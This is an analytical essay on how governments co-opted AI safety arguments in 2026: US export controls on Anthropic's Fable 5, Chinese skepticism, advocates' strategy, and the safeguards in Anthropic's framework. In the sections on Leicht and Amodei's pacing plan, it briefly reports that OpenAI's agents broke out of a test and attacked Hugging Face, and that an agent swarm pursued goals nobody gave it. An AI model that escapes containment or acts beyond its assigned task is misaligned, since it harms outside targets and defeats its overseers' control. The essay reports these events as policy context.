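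There is little evidence for the claim that these episodes cost AI safety advocates support among civil-liberties groups. In Europe, such groups did turn against some of the children's charities that supported message scanning, but no comparable break with AI safety advocates is on record. Anthropic's refusal to help with mass surveillance gave the two sides something in common. Masnick, who often writes about free speech, dismissed the June order as the government "freaking out" over nothing, and within weeks attacked Anthropic's position on open models. He judged each policy by what it would do, and supporting Anthropic over the order did not lead him to support it on open models.

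Researchers abroad had a more direct grievance, since the June order cut them off from Fable 5. But they could blame the Commerce Department at least as easily as they could blame anyone who had warned about AI.

### Credibility in China

Chinese writers doubt the motives behind American safety proposals. In June, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, examined Amodei's essay in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argued that compulsory testing would add little work for Anthropic, which already tests its models heavily, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also noted that the essay's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons covers only domestic use, and wrote that a proposal concerned with the safety of humanity would logically have to apply everywhere.

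The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought that Anthropic's argument about China amounted to keeping capability out of "the wrong state's hands". This might be sound American policy, the firm wrote, but "it is not a safety argument". In the July statement, Amodei ranked the danger of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States above misuse and misaligned models. He then wrote that safety testing would have to be global and that China's government would need to take part. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept tests designed by people whose first aim is to keep it behind.

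China's government and state media also treated the July proposals as protectionism. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought Washington feared losing its technological dominance. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry responded to the distillation charge by saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

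All of this testimony comes from people with a side to defend, and none of it comes from inside a negotiation. Chinese officials might say the same things in public whether or not they privately believed American scientists. Measuring the harm to advocates would require evidence that a proposal failed because of who made it, such as a Chinese delegation rejecting a test from an American group but accepting a similar one from elsewhere.

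### Whether co-optation did the damage

Three other things could explain the losses: who pays advocates, whom they ally with, and how well their predictions have turned out.

Funding is the most likely source of suspicion toward AI safety advocates. Politico's sources complained about it in 2023, before most of the episodes in which a government might have co-opted an AI safety argument. Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic in 2026, when they asked who would profit from a rule. They would have had the same grounds for suspicion if the Commerce Department had taken no action on Fable 5.

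The effects of alliances are harder to separate from those of co-optation. When an American researcher endorses chip controls and the government uses them to stay ahead of China, a reader in Beijing may distrust the researcher because of the endorsement, the government's actions, or both. The July dispute at least shows that an advocate can lose friends without co-optation, since the feared ban never came. However, the Fudan scholars used the June order as evidence of a gap between a company's safety claims and its interests, so the government's conduct made an existing suspicion easier to support.

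Advocates' record of predictions probably matters less. Critics in 2023 called their warnings science fiction, and some of the most important warnings, such as a loss of human control, remain untested. But by the summer of 2026, British and American testers had confirmed much of what advocates had said about hacking. If doubts about their predictions had been the main problem, suspicion should have eased by then, but it grew in July.

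Some critics would also have been hostile anyway. American conservatives cut family planning money even after the Cairo conference had reformed the movement, because they had other reasons to oppose it. Investors who dislike regulation likewise have a reason to repeat any charge against AI safety advocates, whichever explanation is true.

Most of the 2026 evidence also concerns one company. Anthropic sells models, lobbies Congress and has quarrelled with the Pentagon, so its losses may not generalize to a university researcher without those ties. An experiment could separate the causes better than more commentary would. Researchers could give people the same warning from the same scientist, then randomly tell some of them about the scientist's funding, others about a government's misuse of the warning, and others about a past prediction that failed. Comparing these groups with people who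 heard only the warning would show how much trust each fact destroyed. Until someone runs this experiment, the order of events and the critics' own words suggest that funding and alliances were the larger causes and that co-optation made both look worse.

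## How advocates can anticipate and respond

Advocates can often see a government's other aims before they decide whether to help. Jake Sullivan said publicly in 2022 that the United States wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips, so officials had not hidden that purpose from people who backed the chip controls for safety reasons. The decision can still be difficult, because a policy may be worth having even when the government wants it for another reason.

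### When to support a policy with mixed motives

An advocate has to weigh the danger a policy would remove against two ways it could go wrong. The government may drop the policy when its other aim changes, as the Trump administration did when it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Or officials may use the new power to do harm. Support also costs credibility, and advocates pay that cost even if the policy never passes. What they get in return depends on how much their support changes the outcome, which is easy to forget. A rough formula combines these considerations:

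value of supporting = (rise in the chance of passage) × (benefit × chance that it lasts − harm × chance of misuse) − cost to credibility

Suppose a safety group is deciding whether to endorse a bill that would let an agency block dangerous models. All numbers in this example are invented. The rule is worth 100 points if it delivers its full benefit and zero if the government drops it.

| Invented example | Fairly trustworthy agency | Less trustworthy agency | Less trustworthy agency, with court review |
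|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the rule lasts | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Chance that it lasts | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm if officials misuse it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of misuse | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected value of the rule | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Rise in the chance of passage | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Cost to credibility | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of supporting | +5 | −3 | +2 |

The group should support the bill in the first case and hold back in the second, even though the second rule is still slightly better than no rule. In the third case, court review slows the agency and reduces the benefit by a tenth, but it makes misuse so much less likely that the group should again support the bill. If the first bill were almost certain to pass, so that an endorsement raised its chances by only 5 percentage points, the result would be −2.5. The group would then do better leaving the endorsement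 to others and working on the bill's wording.

Nobody knows such numbers accurately. The formula is useful mainly for finding out what people disagree about. Two advocates who argue over whether a bill is "good" may disagree only about how likely misuse is.

Weighing a policy's benefits against its harms fails badly when someone thinks the policy might prevent human extinction. They can rate that benefit so highly that no cruelty by a government would outweigh it. Some campaigners for population control reasoned about famine in much the same way. One defence is to rule out some harms before weighing anything. For instance, advocates can refuse to back any power to punish people without a hearing, whatever danger it might avert.

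### Accepting that the state will take control

In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks advocates have less choice than this. Nation states have repeatedly absorbed technologies that threatened their control over the use of force, and Leicht expects the US government to do the same with AI. Encryption was too elusive for governments to lock down, but frontier AI depends on large data centres and nervous investors, both of which officials can reach.

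Leicht would therefore accept securitisation and try to spread the resulting power. Leicht argues that civilian agencies should stay involved, because once the intelligence agencies have classified the important facts, they can argue that nobody else knows enough to decide. Congress should also pass a modest law soon, rather than wait and write one during an emergency, as it did with the Patriot Act. Leicht favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that gives outside evaluators a role. If those evaluators became better at testing models than the National Security Agency, officials would find it harder to argue that the testing should be secret.

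There is some evidence for this. The American testing centre seemed close to being shut down in 2025, but officials later brought it back in because it did its job well. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, were assigned to investigate what had gone wrong.

But the plan relies on officials who would rather not have the job. Leicht thinks many would rather not, but concedes that none of the measures is "government-proof" against an official who wants it. An administration that wants control over AI companies will not give it up because METR runs better tests. The fatalism is also harmful, because officials meet less resistance if everyone outside has decided that they will win. Leicht's own forecast that restrictions will usually begin as "hard overreach" and then "get shouted down into soft overreach"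 suggests that resistance can weaken them.

### Putting legitimacy before influence

While Leicht focuses on how the state will behave, Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, considers how outsiders see the AI safety community. Its members raise a great deal of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and prefer to give jobs and grants to people who share their worries. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. Outsiders cannot inspect those motives, so they look at who would gain power and push back. Ngo counts hostile journalism and the open-source AI movement among the results, and expects the struggle to get rougher as people who are very good at winning power realise that AI is worth fighting over.

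Ngo would put more effort into informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much power, work that outsiders are less likely to mistake for a power grab. Ngo also advises advocates to care less about whether officials already fear AI and more about whether they are competent. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports that advice, since the officials behind it seem to have been very worried about AI but to have known too little about safeguards.

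A commenter who later reviewed the post thought it had aged poorly. In the commenter's view, any issue that becomes prominent in American politics now becomes partisan, and only electoral reform would change that. On this view, advocates must weigh the attention they want against making one party their enemy, and being polite won't remove that tradeoff. The Republican reaction to the words "AI safety" after 2024 is consistent with this.

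Even so, some of the damage to the community's reputation was avoidable. Politico's story about the Washington fellows would have been much less newsworthy if nobody had asked recipients to keep a licensing proposal off the public internet. Being open about money and drafts has few downsides and doesn't require giving up influence. Ngo cautions, however, that people easily overrate bad publicity and can do themselves more harm by trying to avoid it than the publicity would have done.

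### Refusing the national-security argument

In a critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Gideon Futerman argues that advocates should reject the national-security framing because it encourages an AI race. An advocate who wins a testing rule by warning that China will build advanced AI first gives officials a reason to scrap the rule as soon as it shrinks their country's lead.

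Leicht answers that some AI risks really are national security risks, and that treating "securitisation" as an insult ignores this. A defence ministry has good reason to care about a model that can help someone build a virus, and an advocate who avoided saying so would sound evasive. Rivalry has not ended all cooperation, either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although a hotline would not impose any limits.

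Most of the harm Futerman fears comes from naming a rival, and advocates can discuss security without naming one. They can tell officials about stolen model weights and engineered viruses, which threaten every country, and still decline to sign a letter whose only argument is that America must stay ahead.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Amodei (2026) tries to combine the two arguments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The September essay asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly. They would keep training, but would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and gives two reasons for a change of mind. First, since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up the work of building its own successors. Second, in the attack on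 Hugging Face, a swarm of agents pursued targets that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
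3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the problem of checking compliance seriously.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a request from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The employees wanted the tools for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

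*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but points out that every step benefits Anthropic. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books.

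Those objections concern capture by companies, but a government could also misuse the plan by adopting the part that holds China back and ignoring the part that slows American companies, much as Deng Xiaoping's government took only the advice on population from *The Limits to Growth*. Amodei's November essay makes this easier because it asks for both slower development at home and "holding the line on export controls" abroad. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei specifically asked Congress to pass the three chip bills, which by early December were far closer to becoming law than the five principles for governing American companies. Those principles, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, were still what Amodei called an "early outline".

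Advocates with a package of proposals can ask in advance which piece a government would adopt by itself. The risk is acceptable if that piece would be useful alone. If it only makes sense alongside the rest, they should not offer it separately. For example, a group with influence over the chip bills could make its support conditional on some duty for American developers.

Amodei's November essay contains one good protection against a government that uses a safety law for other purposes. It proposes letting states go further than federal law in most areas and keeping companies liable for harm even if they complied with the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. A federal agency with other aims would then not be the only body able to act on a dangerous model.

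### Building a public movement

A government can quietly trade away a chip rule that few voters have heard of, but it would have more trouble trading away one that millions of people had demanded and were watching. This is the main argument for a broad public movement, which Leicht opposes despite having complained that the founders of AI safety ignored the public.

One problem is that large movements need simple demands, and officials can choose which of them to grant. The simplest demand in AI policy is a ban, which needs more state power than almost anything else advocates have proposed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes it as a plan for comprehensive government control over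 AI and advanced computing. R Street dislikes most AI regulation, but anyone should take this worry seriously, because officials would have to know what is happening in every large data centre to be sure that nobody is building a forbidden system. The commenter on Ngo's post raises another objection, which is that a movement that makes AI a prominent issue will probably make it a partisan one.

Still, public anger is one of the few things that has clearly stopped a government from abusing a policy of this kind. Indian voters voted out the government behind the sterilisation drive without having to design a better family planning programme. A mass movement for AI safety might likewise be more useful for punishing abuses than for writing technical rules. This suggests building the movement around what officials must never do.

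### Limiting the state first

Some libertarians and civil-liberties groups would start there. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a Cato Institute article, argues that the Trump administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. Testing is officially voluntary, but OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House, and Londoño expects retaliation against companies that refuse to cooperate. Londoño usually cites the Food and Drug Administration's approval process as an example of bad regulation, but considers it better than this system because the agency must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, with due process and congressional oversight. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) called guardrails on the government equally urgent.

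The EFF, a digital-rights group, reaches a similar view on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish in court that code is a form of speech. It accepts that AI's hacking abilities may eventually justify limited rules, as long as the rules are "rational and evenhanded". Hacking tests published in July weaken its claim that Mythos was nothing special, but a fair process matters just as much when the danger is real.

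Other proposals would limit what the government itself does with AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests that Congress list "Protected Use Cases" in which the executive branch could not use AI until Congress had approved a detailed plan submitted by the president. Amodei wrote in June that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation. He also warned that AI could work out the intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information.

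If limits must come first, dangerous models could arrive before Congress finishes restraining the executive. A group that opposes every new safety power until then also leaves officials with the old powers they abused. Congress could instead write each new power and its limits into the same law.

### The safeguards in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) proposed such a law in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which came out with Amodei's June essay. The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It includes some but not all of the safeguards lawyers would look for.

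| Safeguard | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Four risks only: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse |
| Published standards | Public risk reports, and standards for evaluators, but no measured limit on acceptable risk |
| Independent evaluators | At least one for each company, with no financial interest in it |
| Equal treatment | The same standards for models of equal capability, and no penalties on unrelated grounds |
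| Notice and reasons | No separate duty, but an agency that has to sue must state its case |
| Quick court review | The agency asks a court for remedies, with a fast track or provisional measures in emergencies |
| Expiry dates | Provisional measures end if no court upholds them, but the power itself has no end date |
| Limits on data use | None on what agencies may do with the information companies give them |

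Anthropic presents its safeguards against overreach as options that legislators can "mix and match". This acknowledges how uncertain the subject is, but it lets Congress adopt the blocking power without the protections.

A limit on scope only works if someone can enforce it in time. Narrow scope would have done little in June, since hacking is on Anthropic's list. The law officials used was also narrow. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Commerce Department applied that rule to all foreign nationals and never specified a military-intelligence use.

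A published standard would have helped more. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that the department could have ended the speculation about its motives by publishing what the threat was, what steps would remove it, and whether other models were likely to share it. Anthropic's framework does not provide such a standard either. It lets the agency act on a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm without specifying how large a risk counts as significant. The White House's own testing framework is no better. Londoño complained in August, in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, that it was invitation-only and that outsiders did not know what the tests measured or how the models had done.

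Anthropic's plan would let the agency act only on one of four violations, not on its own opinion of a model: missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding of significant risk in the company's risk assessment or the evaluator's review. A phone call from the head of Amazon would not have been enough. But Britain's AI Security Institute had already reported progress towards a general way around Fable's safeguards, and officials might have presented that as the required finding of significant risk.

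The second and third violations also leave room for abuse. Whether an evaluator is qualified or had enough time is partly a matter of judgement, and Anthropic would allow the agency to review qualifications case by case. An official with a grudge against a company could attack its evaluator instead of its model. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to keep companies from shopping around for a lenient one. That would help here too, because the government could hardly complain about an evaluator it had chosen by lot. The ratings would still need protection from political pressure, since the agency would award them.

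A requirement of equal treatment would have affected the June order most. The Commerce Department would have had to restrict every model with the same fault or show that Fable was different. Fable's greater abilities might have justified treating it differently, but officials would have had to prove that to a judge.

Anthropic's plan ties notice to court review, since an agency that must file a lawsuit has to tell the company what it has done wrong. The June letter did not do this. The plan's weak point is the emergency route, under which a provisional measure takes effect first and lapses "after a set period" unless a court upholds it. Anthropic doesn't say how long that period should be. With a 14-day limit, an order issued on 12 June would have ended on 26 June, four days before the real one did. A 30-day limit would have made no difference, and the government could have done nearly everything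 it did within the law.

Anthropic proposes that the agency review each year which companies the rules cover, but it proposes no date by which Congress would have to renew the agency's power. The EU's exemption for message scanning is a good argument for setting one. The exemption lapsed in April 2026 and returned in July with encrypted services excluded. Because it had an expiry date, supporters of scanning needed a majority to keep it, whereas opponents would otherwise have needed a majority to change the law. The expiry also left a gap of more than three months. A gap like that would be hard to accept for a rule against engineered viruses, so Congress could let existing restrictions continue while the power to impose new ones lapsed.

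The lack of limits on data use could matter more in the long run, though such limits would not have affected the June order. Under the framework, companies would report serious incidents to the government, which would share the reports with other agencies and national laboratories. A separate intelligence function would combine companies' records of abuse with government reports to show who is misusing AI. Anthropic does not say whether agencies could use those records for immigration cases or ordinary crime, as American agents used delayed-notice searches for drug cases. The omission is odd because Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over surveillance.

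### How a determined government could get around them

All of these safeguards would apply only to the new agency. Londoño observes that an administration needs just one legal tool to retaliate against an AI company, and in 2026 it found two: export controls and the supply-chain designation. Harvard Law Review considers several others, including the Treasury's sanctions powers, and finds that none squarely supports what the government did in June. The letter still worked for 18 days. Congress would have to specify that the new process is the only way to restrict a released model for safety reasons, and even then officials could claim a different reason.

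Officials could also ask informally. When the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, it apparently issued no order that a court could review. Leicht writes that companies now agree to such requests because they fear something worse, and that after June "no sane AI developer" will simply release a frontier model without asking. Rules about lawsuits or equal treatment don't apply to informal requests. At most, a law could require officials to record each request and publish it within, say, 60 days. Companies would still comply, but voters and rivals would find out what they had agreed to.

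The safeguards help most against careless or frightened officials, who were probably the main problem in June. The safeguards would have required these officials to find an evaluator, write down a reason and compare models, and in doing so they might have discovered that the fault was smaller than they thought. Against officials determined to punish a company, safeguards mainly delay them and leave a written record for a judge.

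### What to do after a government has misused the argument

The easiest response is to object in public. Two days after the June order, AI Village and others signed an open letter asking the government to reconsider and return to a more transparent process, according to AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic objected too, though Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) notes that the company did not outright accuse the administration of retaliation. The controls ended 16 days after the letter. The protest's contribution is impossible to determine because Anthropic was negotiating in private at the same time and agreed to new safeguards and commitments. In Leicht's example, David Sacks fought the first version of the June executive order from inside the administration's circle but obtained only a short delay and less time for officials to examine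 each model.

Public dissent can also help the AI safety community's reputation, whatever the government does. Some people in the community had hoped that a careful company would build a lead and use it to do safety work. The order held back the company many of them had in mind, so they had an obvious reason to object. The community would have helped its reputation more by defending a company it disliked, as the R Street Institute did when it defended Anthropic.

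Advocates have seldom withdrawn their support, so there is little evidence on whether doing so works. The foreign bodies that backed family planning in India and China continued their support despite the coercion, and neither government depended on them much.

The American testing centre is more dependent on its supporters, because it needs skilled staff and voluntary access to models. It would struggle if safety researchers and companies left, but they have good reasons to stay: the tests would get worse without them, and companies might face retaliation. Supporters can make a threat to leave more believable by stating their conditions in advance. A group that endorses a blocking power could announce at the time that it will withdraw its support if the government uses the power against one company without giving reasons. This takes almost no effort, and it makes the group less likely to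 be accused of changing sides if it objects later.

Lawsuits have produced the clearest results. The case before Judge Lin, in which the EFF filed a brief supporting Anthropic, revealed Pentagon emails and memos that public argument would not have. But the two conflicting rulings showed that a company can prove retaliation in one court and still be blacklisted after a ruling in another.

Courts also take longer to rule than the government takes to issue an export letter. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March and won its first ruling 17 days later, which is fast for a federal court. At that speed, a challenge filed on the day of the June order would have won a ruling one day before the government withdrew the order. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before it ended.

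The legal question in that case will come up again. An export of technology inside the United States requires a "release", and according to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as one. A person who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or code. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of product they exist for. After a ruling for either side, every AI company would know whether a similar letter could apply to it.

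The remaining response is to rewrite the proposal. This worked best in the EU, where negotiations reduced compulsory scanning of encrypted messages to voluntary scanning of unencrypted ones. Parliament could refuse to pass the original, but most advocates have no such veto. The population movement had no veto when it rewrote its principles at the 1994 Cairo conference, and sterilisation camps kept operating in India for at least another twenty years.

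Amodei's November principles are also a redraft, written five months after the June order. All five concern what companies must do or how fast they may go, and none limits the government. A version that took account of the June order would make Anthropic's optional safeguards compulsory and stop the Commerce Department from using export letters on models already on sale. The Congress that meets in January 2027 could pass it, but President Trump would then have to sign a law giving up a power his administration has already found useful.
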